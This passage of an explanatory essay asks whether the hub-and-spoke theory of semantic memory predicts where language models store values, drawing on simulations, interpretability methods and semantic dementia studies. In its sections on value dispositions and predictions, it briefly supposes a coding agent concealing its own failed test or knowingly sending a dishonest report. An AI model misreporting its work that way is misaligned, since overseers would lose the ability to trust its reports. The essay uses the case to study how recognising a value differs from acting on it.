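# Whether hub-and-spoke theories of human semantics predict where AI models store values

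## The theory, the models and what it means to store a value

In the hub-and-spoke theory from cognitive neuroscience, the human brain relies on two kinds of region, spokes and a hub, to store the meanings of things. Each spoke holds one kind of information about a thing, such as its look or sound. The hub combines this information into a single concept. In this theory, the hub is in the anterior temporal lobe (ATL), the front of the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a progressive disease in which ATL tissue shrinks and people lose knowledge of concepts, whether they meet them as words, pictures or sounds.

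Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also handle concepts, including moral ones such as fairness and honesty. Researchers who want to inspect or change a model's values need to know where in the network to look, and they can use the hub-and-spoke theory of the brain to make a guess. Judging that guess requires both evidence and a clear account of what it means for a network to "store" a value.

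### One concept, many sources

The hub-and-spoke theory assigns different parts of a person's knowledge of an object to different spokes. Someone who knows flutes knows the thin tube with its keys, the breathy sound, and roughly how the fingers sit. They know the word, and they know facts that people mostly learn through language, such as that a flute counts as a woodwind although most flutes are metal. They may also have feelings about flutes, such as pleasure or the dread of childhood lessons. On the theory, the look belongs to visual cortex, the sound to auditory cortex, and the handling to parietal regions that guide skilled movement. Valence, which is how good or bad something feels, has its own spoke, which the theory links to the orbitofrontal cortex at the base of the frontal lobes. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (Lambon Ralph, 2014) divides knowledge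 of an elephant in the same way, from its shape, colour and smell to its name.

The hub gives the spokes a common route to one another, so a person who hears a flute behind a door can picture it and name it. Direct connections between the spokes could also do this, but they are bad at generalising by meaning. A flute looks like a curtain rail or a length of copper pipe, but it is closer in meaning to drums and cellos, which neither look nor sound like it. Someone who learns that a school lends out flutes and cellos will guess that it also lends drums, but not curtain rails. According to *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe*, this kind of generalisation may be the "core essence" of semantic memory.

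Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, measured how far surface features mislead about meaning. They took 618 different properties that 20 people had listed for 62 animals, fruits and artefacts, and grouped the objects by the share of properties each pair had in common. Animals, fruits and artefacts formed three separate groups. They then grouped the same objects, plus two vegetables, by the visual features shared in drawings by eight people. Animals again formed a separate group, but the fruits were now mixed with the artefacts. Which things an apple resembles therefore depends on whether one compares descriptions or drawings. This conflict was confined to fruits and vegetables. Descriptions and drawings mostly agreed for the other objects, so appearance is a partial guide to meaning.

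Lambon Ralph adds a logical argument. He borrows from Wittgenstein the idea of a category with no defining feature, and illustrates it with four members that each lack a different one of four features, so no feature is common to them all. He also argues that a single layer of feature detectors cannot sort real concepts because they are not linearly separable, meaning that no weighted sum of the features, with one cut-off, puts the members on one side and everything else on the other. The four-member example supports only the first point, because each member has three of the four features, so a sum with equal weights and a cut-off of three would pick them out.

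A single layer cannot pick out a category whose members have feature A or feature B but not both. The weights on A and B must each reach the cut-off alone, and the cut-off must be above zero to exclude things with neither feature. A thing with both features then scores at least twice the cut-off, so it is wrongly included. An extra layer solves the problem because it can contain a unit that responds only when both features are present and lowers the score. In computational terms, the hub is this extra layer, which recodes the features before they are used to sort things into categories. How many everyday concepts have this structure is an empirical question.

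Lambon Ralph compares the hub to the grid that all maps of a country share. A geological map and a farming map record different things on the same grid, and if nobody has surveyed a square for wheat, one can estimate its wheat from the neighbouring squares. The grid itself contains no information about wheat. Rogers and colleagues likewise describe the hub's patterns as free of explicit content. The patterns place things nearer to or further from one another in a way that lets the spokes produce the right answer. Lambon Ralph complains that other researchers have recast the theory as "hub-only" and then contrasted it with theories of distributed knowledge. He calls this a false contrast because, in his view, the hub and spokes always produce a concept together.

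### From convergence zones to semantic control

The idea of spokes is much older than the idea of a hub. In the nineteenth century the neurologists Theodor Meynert and Carl Wernicke proposed that a concept is a web of linked memory images in different parts of the cortex. In Wernicke's example, the concept of a rose links an image of touch in one place to a visual image in another. Since the web had no centre, they expected that only very widespread damage would destroy concepts, which semantic dementia has shown to be wrong.

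Damasio (1989), in *The Brain Binds Entities and Events by Multiregional Activation from Convergence Zones*, proposed convergence zones as a solution to the binding problem, which is how people experience a thing as a whole when widely separated brain regions represent its properties. Damasio and Damasio (1994), in *The Convergence Zone Framework*, define a convergence zone as an ensemble of neurons in which many feedforward and feedback loops make contact. When several regions are active together, synapses in the zone strengthen. Later, part of the original pattern, such as the sound of a flute, is enough for the zone to reactivate the rest. They estimated that the brain has thousands of these zones, arranged in a hierarchy. Low ones tie a tool's colour to its shape, and the highest, in the most anterior temporal and frontal regions, tie entities into events. A convergence zone works as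 a pointer, recording which other regions to activate and when, rather than storing a picture of the flute.

Rogers and colleagues replaced the many zones with one hub. The hub learns which things are alike when all the sources are considered together, which a pointer does not need to do. They built the idea as a small neural network in which visual and verbal units communicate through a middle layer, and they simulated semantic dementia by damaging that layer.

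*The Differential Contributions of Conceptual Representation Format and Language Structure* (2017), a review of disputes over the theory, identifies the classical version as that of Patterson and colleagues (2007), in which concepts have a single "amodal" format, one that belongs to no particular sense. Lambon Ralph later preferred the word "transmodal" because many readers took "amodal" to mean abstract symbols cut off from experience, whereas he holds that the hub distils its concepts from experience. *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components* (Chiou and Lambon Ralph, 2019) presents the theory as a middle ground between the view that knowledge is purely symbolic and the view that sensory and motor information is enough. In newer versions the hub is also graded, so that its centre handles all kinds of information equally, while the parts around it are more specialised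 for whichever input they connect to most strongly. The tip of the temporal lobe, with its strong links to the orbitofrontal cortex, is somewhat specialised for social concepts.

By 2017 the theory had become one half of a larger framework called controlled semantic cognition. The other half is control, the processes that activate the knowledge a task needs and suppress the rest. Lambon Ralph points out that playing a piano requires different knowledge about it than moving it across a room. The framework assigns control to a separate network, which includes parts of the prefrontal cortex. Valence is one of the framework's spokes, alongside vision, sound, speech, function and skilled movement.

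This arrangement may be relevant to values because it separates what a thing means from how good or bad it feels, and separates both from how knowledge is selected for use. But the founding work was about objects. Damasio and Damasio restricted their chapter to concrete entities, and Rogers and colleagues worked with things like birds, vehicles and tools. Fairness, unlike these, can't be drawn and has no characteristic sound. Applying the theory to moral concepts therefore goes beyond this work, though it is reasonable because the theory's proponents intend the hub to serve abstract ideas as well.

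### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which normally stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each text.

Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

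stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP neurons

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at the word "it" can include what "it" refers to. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work on one token at a time. Each responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own pattern in proportion to its response. Because layers add to the stream, what layer 5 wrote may still be readable at layer 30. Some researchers think that the middle layers bring meaning together much as the brain's hub does, which is called the semantic hub hypothesis.

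A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which one property varies. The simplest way to find a direction uses only averages. Suppose the list has just two numbers, and a researcher runs the model on many texts about moral cases and many neutral texts. The activations average (3, 2) on the moral texts and (0, −2) on the neutral ones.

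- The difference between the averages is (3 − 0, 2 − (−2)) = (3, 4).
- Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).
- A new text produces the activation (2, 1). Its score on the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

On the same scale, the moral average scores 3.4 and the neutral average scores −1.6. The halfway point is 0.9, so a score of 2.0 puts the new text on the moral side. A direction with a cut-off like this is a basic probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Researchers usually fit probes to labelled examples by more elaborate methods, but those probes still score a text with the same kind of weighted sum.

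Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. Adding two units of the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns (2, 1) into (3.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.0. Ablation means removing something to see what fails without it. Ablating the same direction subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1), leaving (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron or a whole attention head.

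All of this requires the researcher to know which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder can be used without knowing that. It splits activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once, and each part has a direction, called a feature. People label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one and deciding what those texts have in common, and they can get the label wrong.

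### Knowing, judging and acting

The direction (0.6, 0.8) separates moral cases from neutral ones, but not good conduct from bad. It may reflect only subject matter, since texts about moral cases contain words like "stole" and "promised". Calling it "the model's morality" would conflate several meanings of "value".

A value concept is knowledge of what a value means. A person who has the concept of honesty can define it, give examples, and tell it apart from tact. A value judgement is a rating of a particular case as good or bad by some standard, for example, that a builder was dishonest to hide a crack from a buyer. The standard need not be the judge's own. For example, a historian can rate an act by the code of a Roman senator. A value disposition is the tendency to act on a value. Many people know what honesty is and judge lies correctly, but still lie.

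The same division applies to language models. A model gives a definition when asked what honesty means, and a judgment when asked whether a contractor who conceals a failed test is being honest. When the model is working as a coding agent and its own test fails, it may report the failure or conceal it, and neither earlier answer guarantees which it will do. Evidence from people with brain damage also supports distinguishing definition, judgment and conduct, because some kinds of damage change people's conduct but spare their knowledge of the norms they break.

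The subtraction is the same for all three senses, but the texts being compared differ. Comparing texts about honesty with texts about courage would give a direction for the concept. A direction for the judgement requires comparing honest and dishonest acts in otherwise similar stories. A direction for the disposition requires comparing runs of one task in which the model itself reports the failure with runs in which it hides it. The three resulting directions are not guaranteed to be close to one another.

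### What counts as being stored

The claim that a model stores a value in a certain part can mean that the part passes any of three tests:

- A probe can read the value there.
- The behaviour that depends on the value fails without that part.
- Changing that part is enough to change the behaviour.

Reading is the easiest test to pass and the weakest, because a probe may pick up the wording of the input or find information in the activations that no later layer uses.

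Removal is a stronger test, but it can mislead in both directions. Deleting a model's first layer will ruin its judgments about fairness, but also its grammar, so the test means little unless other abilities survive. And if two parts do the same job, removing one of them may have no visible effect. The third test can also mislead, because a large enough push may work by a route that the model never uses on its own.

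Neuropsychologists met a deeper difficulty with removal long before language models existed. When damage to a region abolishes some knowledge, the region may have contained that knowledge or the means of reassembling it from elsewhere. Damasio and Damasio distinguish the place that gives access to knowledge from the place that represents it, and they argue for reassembly. They reason that whole categories would vanish if the damaged regions had held the knowledge, but the losses instead follow the complexity of what the person has to retrieve. Damage to early visual cortex takes away the ability to see or imagine colour, whereas damage at the front of the temporal lobes takes away knowledge of particular people and places but leaves knowledge of colours and the parts of things intact.

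The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. Lambon Ralph explains much the same gradient by precision. Telling one person from another takes finer detail than telling a person from a house, so damage to a single hub will impair knowledge of individuals first. The difference between storing content and giving access to it matters in practice to someone trying to remove a harmful disposition from a model. If the part they deleted only gave access to the content, the content may still be there, and another prompt or a little retraining may reach it.

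"Where" is ambiguous too, since a researcher may localise a value to a layer, a component, a direction or a set of weights. A layer is the depth at which the value can be read or has its effect. Because the stream carries earlier results forward, a probe may succeed at a later layer than the one that computed the value. A component is a particular head or neuron that does the computation. A direction can span many neurons and not be located in any single one. In the two-number example, deleting the first number still leaves the moral average at 1.6 and the neutral average at −1.6, so the direction still separates them with half of the "neurons" gone.

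Weights persist after the text is finished, when the activations no longer exist. Rogers and colleagues write that once training has set their network's connections so that it answers correctly, its semantic knowledge "is stored in its weights". In this sense of "stored", a direction is the form a value takes while the model is running. A researcher who finds an honesty direction at layer 20 has learned how honesty appears at that layer, but still has to find out which weights produce that direction.

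## What the theory predicts for language models

The hub-and-spoke theory may apply to language models, even though they have no temporal lobes, because it is partly a theory of learning. Its proponents have tested that part in small artificial networks. If those networks need a hub for computational reasons, other networks that learn from similar material may develop one too.

### Why a network might need a hub

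In Rogers and colleagues' network, the hub is the layer between the visual and verbal units. A visual unit stands for a property such as being round, and a verbal unit stands for a name or a statement such as "can fly". The visual and verbal layers are not directly connected, so everything that passes between them goes through the hub.

The researchers trained the network on 48 invented objects in six categories, with features modelled on people's descriptions and drawings. To teach it naming, they switched on the visual units for one object, let activity spread through the network, and then removed the input. They compared the resulting activity with the correct answer and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. On other trials they gave the network a name or a description, and it had to supply the rest. They did not specify what patterns the hub should use.

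After 400 passes through the training set, the hub had arranged the objects differently from either of the other layers. The training patterns reproduced the conflict over fruits, which stand apart in descriptions but mix with artefacts in drawings. The hub learned a compromise in which fruits formed a separate group much closer to the artefacts than to the animals. The learning rule explains this without relying on biology. Two objects that look alike and have similar descriptions change the weights in similar ways, so they end up with similar patterns in the hub.

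This network had a hub because its designers built one in. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* (2023) points out that simulations of this kind commonly assume that meaning is localised in the ATL hub. A better test is to compare networks with and without a hub, as Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) did in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*. They built seven networks with equal numbers of units and connections but different wiring. In one, three artificial senses exchanged information directly. Others had a separate hub for each pair of senses, one hub for all three, or paired hubs that fed into a common hub. The networks learned 16 items, each with 12 features in every sense. Conceptually related items were only weakly similar within any single sense.

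The researchers scored each network by correlating the items' true similarities, across all their features, with the similarities between the items' patterns in the hidden layers. A perfect score would be 1. All seven networks learned to produce the right outputs. The one without any hub learned fastest, but its internal patterns matched the concepts worst. So a language model's correct answers are not evidence that it has a hub.

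In a second round, each network also received a control signal that specified which sense to answer in, much as a person can name a piano without miming how to play it. A single hub shared by all three senses now scored about 0.22 higher than paired hubs. Moving the hub one layer further from the senses added about 0.14, although this had made no measurable difference without the control signal. Adding a few shortcut connections between the senses and the hub added another 0.14. Paired hubs were harmful even when the network also had a shared hub, because information could take the shorter routes through the pairs and training therefore put little pressure on the shared hub to learn.

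The networks did best when the control signal reached only the senses or the layer next to them. Connecting it to the hub instead lowered the score by about 0.3, because the hub then represented the same item differently in different tasks. When the researchers added noise to the control signal, the network tended to produce features that the task did not require, whereas when they cut connections in the hub, it more often produced the right kind of feature with the wrong content.

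Unlike these two networks, the one Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018) built in *Concepts, Control, and Context* handles sequences of words. Its hub receives one word at a time from a vocabulary of 64, together with a copy of its own previous state, and learns to predict the next word. For concrete words, it also learns to produce the sensory and motor properties of the object named. The 32 abstract words have no such properties, so the network has to learn their meanings from the words around them.

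The same hub units came to represent both kinds of word. "Journey" and "distance" ended up near the vehicle words because they occurred in similar contexts. Meanings also shifted by degrees with context. After "truck", the hub's pattern for "pump" resembled its patterns for words related to petrol, and after "shoe" it resembled those for clothing. After "deposit", which had never appeared with "pump" in training, the pattern fell between the two. A separate control mechanism strengthens weak associations when a task requires them, and the researchers could damage it independently of the hub.

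### Why losing half a hub can do little harm

Damage to the ATL on only one side of the brain often has little effect. In *Taking both sides* (2010), only one of 20 patients with one-sided temporal damage had even a mild impairment on comprehension tests. This is only partly because each side can stand in for the other. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (2013), Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues split the hub of the Rogers network into two halves with only sparse links between them. They cut about the same total number of connections either from one half or evenly from both. Losing one half completely had a relatively small effect, but spreading the same amount of damage over both halves had a severe one.

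They explain the difference with a simplified calculation. Suppose that a picture of a zebra and the word "zebra" at first produce identical patterns in each half of the hub, a similarity of 1. If a fraction R of the connections into one half survives, the similarity between its two patterns falls, on average, to R. Its signal also becomes weaker, so the weight of its contribution to the whole falls to R as well. If R₁ and R₂ are the fractions that survive in the two halves, the similarity across the whole hub is:

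(R₁ × R₁ + R₂ × R₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂)

- Cutting half the connections on both sides gives (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 1 = 0.5.
- Cutting all the connections on one side gives (0 + 1) ÷ 1 = 1.
- Cutting half the connections on one side gives (0.25 + 1) ÷ 1.5 = 0.83.

Losing some of the connections in one half can be worse than losing that half altogether, because the damaged half still contributes a distorted signal. If it is lost completely, it contributes nothing and the intact half determines the result. The effect also appeared in networks that pass signals in one direction only, as a transformer does within each token's stack of layers.

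### Five predictions

The simulations concern objects and ordinary words, so applying them to values in language models is an extrapolation. They suggest five predictions.

1. Languages and modalities meet in a shared intermediate representation. A model that writes both English and French needs different words for the same meaning, just as the networks of Jackson and colleagues had to express one item in different senses. English and French sentences about a broken promise should therefore produce similar activations somewhere between input and output. A probe for honesty trained on English should also work on French.

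2. Value concepts lie in this representation among other concepts, with no module of their own. Fairness should lie near whatever shares its contexts, perhaps referees and inheritances. Finding a direction for fairness would not contradict this, because a direction can run through neurons that also help to represent many other things. Finding a set of neurons whose removal abolished moral concepts and spared all others would be strong evidence against it.

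3. Recognising a value and acting on it can come apart. If control is separate from the hub, a change in control can alter behaviour while the concept remains intact. A coding agent could represent its own report as dishonest and still send it. However, control in these simulations only selects which knowledge a task needs. It includes no motives, so the theory allows for this separation without indicating how common it is.

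4. Damage blurs many related concepts, the specific ones first, and does not delete one cleanly. In the Rogers network, the name "zebra" applies only to a small region of the hub's space, whereas what is true of all animals applies to a large one. Moderate damage can push the zebra's pattern into the horse's region, and severe damage leaves only what animals have in common. A damaged language model might similarly confuse betraying a confidence with lying, and later represent both merely as bad.

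5. Partial damage does little because the hub is redundant. Removing a modest share of the neurons that represent honesty should leave the concept usable. The split-hub simulation adds a condition, which is that damage confined to one part should do less harm than the same amount spread evenly.

How concepts blur depends on the training material and the kind of damage. An earlier hub simulation had found that cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts alike, while adding noise to the weights impaired animals more. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) reports two attempted replications, one of them successful, and traces the discrepancy to the objects used in training. With the original Rogers objects, cutting connections impaired artefacts more than animals. Related concepts in a language model may therefore suffer together,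 but the theory gives no reason to expect honesty to fail before courage.

These simulations also inflict damage at random. Computing a direction for one concept and removing it is much more precise, so semantic dementia is a poor guide to its effects. Even if that removed a single value without affecting anything else, the prediction about diffuse damage could still be right.

The theory does not predict which layer engineers should examine, which neurons they should change, or which values a model will act on. In the best network of Jackson and colleagues, the hub is the layer furthest from the senses. A language model takes in words at its first layer and produces them at its last, so the equivalent is somewhere in the middle, which in a 60-layer model could be layer 15 or layer 45. Individual neurons are even harder to predict, because a hub unit need not represent any one property and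 training starts from random weights. The theory does not predict conduct because a good hub would represent cruelty as well as it represents kindness, since understanding an ordinary novel requires both.

### Where the analogy is weak

Long connections in the brain take up space and energy, so they must be sparse. A transformer doesn't have this constraint, because all its layers share the residual stream. This removes one reason to expect a hub in one compact place. There is still reason to expect a shared representation, because the simulated hubs formed better concepts even when every network had the same number of connections.

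The residual stream is a more serious problem. In the simulations, a hub learned the concepts only if information had to pass through it. In a transformer, the stream can carry a word's original features past every intermediate layer, and the model may be able to do some tasks, such as copying a name, without using the name's meaning. The helpful shortcuts in the 2021 simulations were much more limited. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026), in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, compare them to the skip connections in deep networks, which make up the residual stream, but note that a skip connection passes on everything in a layer, whereas the simulations' shortcuts connect particular pairs of units through learned weights.

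A transformer uses the same weights for every token, whatever its language. In earlier simulations, networks used what different inputs had in common only when those inputs passed through the same units and weights. Transformers meet this condition, but that may not be enough. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so English and French could occupy different directions within it and share little.

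Control also works differently in language models than in the simulations, where it is a separate signal and the researchers choose where it enters. A language model receives its instructions as text, in the same stream as the material it works on, and attention heads can carry them into any layer. Jackson and colleagues found that control connected to every layer produced worse concepts than control connected to the senses alone. In Hoffman and colleagues' network, the hub does take in context directly, but that context consists of earlier inputs, which help determine what a word means. An instruction to hide a failed test instead affects what the model should do with a meaning it already has. A transformer has no built-in barrier between these two kinds of context, so the case for separating recognition from action is weaker there than in the brain.

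Many language models also learn from text alone, so they have something like a single sense. Rogers and colleagues raised this objection in 2004 to statistical methods that derived word meanings from text, arguing that verbal descriptions obscure visual similarities, such as those between fruits and small artefacts. Different languages can substitute only loosely for different senses, because English and French are far more alike than a flute's shape and its sound.

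A text-only model's lack of sight may matter less for value concepts, since the Hoffman network learned abstract words that had no sensory properties of their own. Its lack of feeling may matter more, because people have a spoke for valence and the model has only descriptions of feelings such as guilt and relief. Training that rewards some answers over others might play a role similar to the valence spoke, but these simulations don't test that.

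Scale and architecture are further reasons for caution. The "deep" networks in the 2021 study had two hidden layers and 60 hidden units. Most of the simulated networks also let activity circulate until it settled, which partly explains why a damaged network confuses a zebra with a horse. A transformer does not settle this way within a single token, so its errors could differ.

### What rival theories predict

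In a distributed-only theory, the spokes communicate directly, without a hub. A language model built this way would keep a separate representation for each language and learn links between them. A probe for honesty trained on English would fail on French, and an edit that made the model more honest in English might leave its French answers unchanged. The hubless network's poor results in the 2021 simulations suggest that this is a bad way to form concepts. But that network still gave the right answers, so its results are not evidence that transformers avoid this design.

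If there are several convergence zones, the sharing should be patchy. English and French might meet at one point in the model and text and images at another, and removing one of these points would break that link but not the others. Since Damasio's zones are only pointers, similar concepts need not have similar patterns there. In practice, several zones may be hard to distinguish from a graded hub. For example, either theory could account for a probe for fairness that transfers well from English to French but poorly to photographs of people sharing food.

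Some researchers propose that two brain systems handle different types of relationship. One, in the anterior temporal lobes, groups things of the same kind. The other, in the parietal lobes, links things that occur together, like a knife and butter. For values, this would mean that honesty's link to sincerity is separate from its link to courtrooms, and damage could remove one and spare the other. Hoffman and colleagues' network learned both types in a single hub, though not equally well. The average similarity between two concrete items was 0.44 within a category and 0.01 across categories, rising to 0.10 for items from different categories that often occurred together.

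According to category-specific theories, the brain has separate systems for kinds of things, such as animals, tools and people. Extended to values, these theories predict a moral module, and the natural test is to remove the suspected part and check whether only moral knowledge fails. But selective failure can occur without a module. In *Category-Specific Semantic Deficits in Focal and Widespread Brain Damage*, Devlin, Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1998) simulated a network with separate regions for types of feature but not for categories. Damage still impaired some categories more than others, mainly because categories differ in how their features correlate.

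Moral words could be vulnerable for a similar reason, since many of them appear alongside blame, praise and strong emotion. An ablation that impaired a model's handling of "honesty" and "cruelty" but not "hammer" would therefore be weak evidence for a moral module. A fairer test would compare moral words with words such as "grief" and "luck", which are also abstract and often emotional but do not name values.

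## Damage to the anterior temporal lobes

The researchers who damaged simulated hubs were imitating a real disease, semantic dementia. In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who could not recognise objects by sight. *An update on semantic dementia* (2016) recounts that she traced the problem to semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of what things are. In *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, Silveri (2025) notes that the patients lost specific facts about a thing before general ones, and that they kept most of their language and their memory for events. Julie Snowden and colleagues gave the condition its name in 1989 and linked it to shrinkage of the ATLs.

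The loss can be narrow at first. *Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia* describes AM, a 70-year-old retired merchant seaman who could talk very well about the recent invasion of Afghanistan, though he could not recall the World Trade Centre's name. He also accurately described a day trip to France from the previous week. He could name a jacket, a sleeve and a cuff, but not less common things. According to *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition*, people with semantic dementia typically speak fluently, with largely intact grammar and pronunciation, and keep their spatial skills.

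These patients' mistakes resemble those of the damaged networks. In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019) describe calling a tiger "dog" and a rabbit "animal" as typical naming errors. The problem extends beyond words. In *Frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, Thompson, Kobylecki and colleagues (2026) list faces, objects, everyday sounds, smells, tastes and things felt by touch among the things patients stop understanding. This breadth is the main clinical argument for a hub, since someone who had lost only a visual spoke should still know what a kettle's whistle means.

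*Semantic dementia* (2024), a clinical article, counts moral and societal rules as part of semantic memory. If that is right, the disease should erode them too. But patients do badly on questions about most things, so doing badly on questions about norms doesn't show that norms are stored separately. To test that, researchers have to compare patients' social knowledge with other knowledge of similar difficulty.

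### Social and non-social knowledge compared

In *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* (2024), Rouse, Halai and colleagues made this comparison in 48 people with frontotemporal dementia, a family of diseases that shrink the frontal and temporal lobes. Of these, 22 had semantic dementia and 26 had the behavioural variant, which typically begins with changes in conduct. The study also included 18 people who had had one ATL removed to treat epilepsy, the left in 11 and the right in seven, and 19 healthy controls of about the same age as the dementia patients.

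Researchers disagree about what makes a concept social, so the tests covered famous people, emotions, sarcasm, words such as "uncle" and "infant", abstract social words, and norms. Where possible, each test had a non-social counterpart. For example, participants matched famous faces to names and did the same with landmarks, which are also unique. In the synonym tests, the social and non-social words were equally common, easy to picture and variable in meaning.

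The Social Norms Questionnaire describes 22 behaviours and asks whether each would be appropriate in front of a stranger or an acquaintance. This makes it a test of value judgement, and of manners more than of fairness or cruelty. The average scores on it and on three other tests were:

| Group | Social norms (of 22) | Social synonyms (of 36) | Non-social synonyms (of 36) | Picture naming (of 32) |
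|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 20.0 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 31.9 |
| Semantic dementia | 15.5 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 13.0 |
| Behavioural variant | 15.4 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| Left ATL removed | 19.4 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| Right ATL removed | 19.9 | 32.3 | 34.9 | 31.9 |

Guessing on every item of the norms questionnaire would give a score of about 11, so both dementia groups scored roughly halfway between normal and chance. Semantic dementia also lowered scores on the two kinds of synonym about equally, by 8.8 points for social words and 10.1 for non-social ones.

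Rouse and colleagues combined each dementia patient's results on the social tests into one score and those on the non-social tests into another. The two scores correlated at 0.85, so they shared about 72% of their variation (0.85 squared). Some of that correlation must come from the stage of the disease, because people with advanced dementia do badly on both kinds of test.

A further analysis deals with this problem better. The researchers combined all the tests and looked for a few underlying components that would account for most of the differences between patients. The largest component reflected general severity and explained 60% of the variation. Another, which they called semantic memory, explained 12.5%. Picture naming, both kinds of synonym, famous faces, landmarks and the norms questionnaire all contributed to it. Social and non-social knowledge therefore still varied together across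 patients once the analysis had separated out general severity.

If the brain stored social concepts separately, damage should occasionally impair them alone. When the researchers compared each patient's two synonym scores, they found nobody with a selective loss of social words. Twenty-two patients did significantly worse on non-social words, but this is probably weak evidence about the brain, because the healthy controls were almost perfect on those words and varied very little (a standard deviation of 0.6, against 1.3 for social words). The average patient with semantic dementia was about 17 control standard deviations below normal on non-social words and 7 below on social ones, although the raw losses were similar.

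These results support the prediction that norms have no store of their own, but only at the coarse scale of the damage this disease causes. If the ATL held two separate stores side by side, the disease would shrink both, and the patients' scores would look much the same.

### Total damage and lopsided damage

The researchers also had brain scans of 34 of the dementia patients. For each side of the brain they measured how far the volume of the ATL was from what they would expect in a healthy person of the same age and head size. They combined the two differences in two ways:

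total = left + right

asymmetry = left − right

A patient who is 0.2 below normal on each side has a total of −0.4 and an asymmetry of 0. A patient who is 0.3 below normal on the right and normal on the left has a smaller total loss (−0.3) but a larger asymmetry (0.3).

Total ATL volume strongly predicted the semantic memory component. With the other measures held constant, a patient with one standard deviation more ATL tissue scored 0.88 standard deviations higher. Asymmetry between the left and right ATLs added almost nothing (0.05). Asymmetry did predict scores on both naming tests, which were lower when the loss was greater on the left, so the method could detect a difference between the sides.

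This link is between ATL volume and the semantic component as a whole. When the researchers repeated the analysis on individual tests, they found significant results for naming, faces, landmarks, and general memory and language scales, but not for the norms questionnaire.

The group averages also suggest that something besides the ATL affects knowledge of norms, or at least the ability to answer questions about them. People with semantic dementia had lost more than twice as much ATL tissue as those with the behavioural variant and named less than half as many pictures, yet the two groups scored almost the same on norms. One possible reason is that frontal damage makes people answer carelessly. Snowden and colleagues point out that patients with the behavioural variant sometimes answer multiple-choice questions by personal preference or at random. One of their patients correctly named nine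 pictures, then failed to pick out the same nine when given their names.

### Removing one lobe

Surgery for epilepsy shows the effects of one-sided damage more clearly than dementia, which nearly always affects both sides. After surgery, the average norms score was 19.4 for people without a left ATL and 19.9 for people without a right one, neither reliably different from the controls' 20.0. The patients were on average more than ten years younger than the controls, which could hide a small loss.

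They did have some semantic impairment. On the semantic memory component, 10 of the 11 left-sided patients and 4 of the 7 right-sided ones scored below the cut-off derived from the controls. But their losses were far milder than those in semantic dementia, and the amount of missing tissue does not fully explain the difference. The right-sided patients averaged −0.30 in total ATL volume, not reliably different from the −0.38 of the semantic dementia group. Yet they named 31.9 of the 32 pictures on average, while the semantic dementia group named 13.0.

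This fits the prediction that partial damage has little effect, especially when it is confined to one part of the hub. But the brain's hub has left and right halves that have learned much the same things. A language model has no obvious equivalent of these halves, so its concepts will be this robust only if training has duplicated them in some other way.

Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018), in *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*, studied a larger surgical group of 20 people after left removal and 20 after right removal, along with 20 controls. They used hard tests to detect small deficits. For example, participants had to say "daffodil" rather than just "flower". In earlier work they cite, surgical patients got about 85% of such names right, compared with over 95% for healthy people and often 20% or less for people with semantic dementia.

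Both surgical groups were worse than controls at recognising famous faces and at identifying emotions from facial expressions, and the two groups did not differ on either task. People without a left ATL had more trouble with naming and written words. People without a right ATL were worse at picking out a famous face from among three strangers. Rice and colleagues attribute these differences to the left ATL's stronger connections to the speech areas, which are mostly on the left. The surgeons had removed about 70% more tissue on the right, where they had less need to protect language, but correcting for this changed almost none of the results.

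On a test of which pictures belong together, the two groups of surgical patients were nearly as accurate as the controls (78% and 79%, against 81%) but took about 2.5 seconds to answer instead of 1.8. Both groups were also slower at comparing numbers, and the slowing was no greater on a synonym test than on the number test. The cause could therefore be long-standing epilepsy or its medication rather than a weakened hub.

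The patients' families filled in a questionnaire, which showed no difference between left and right removal in disinhibited, abnormal or repetitive behaviour. The study had no ratings of the controls, so it doesn't establish that the patients behaved normally. But it is evidence against the idea that losing the right ATL is enough to cause the marked social changes seen in some dementia patients.

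### Frontal shrinkage and epilepsy

Studies of disease and surgery both leave a gap in the evidence on how ATL damage affects judgements about norms. In semantic dementia, patients who have lost more of the ATL have also lost more of the orbitofrontal cortex, with a correlation of 0.78 in the study by Rouse and colleagues. The hub-and-spoke theory places the valence spoke in this part of the frontal lobes, so damage there could plausibly affect judgements about norms.

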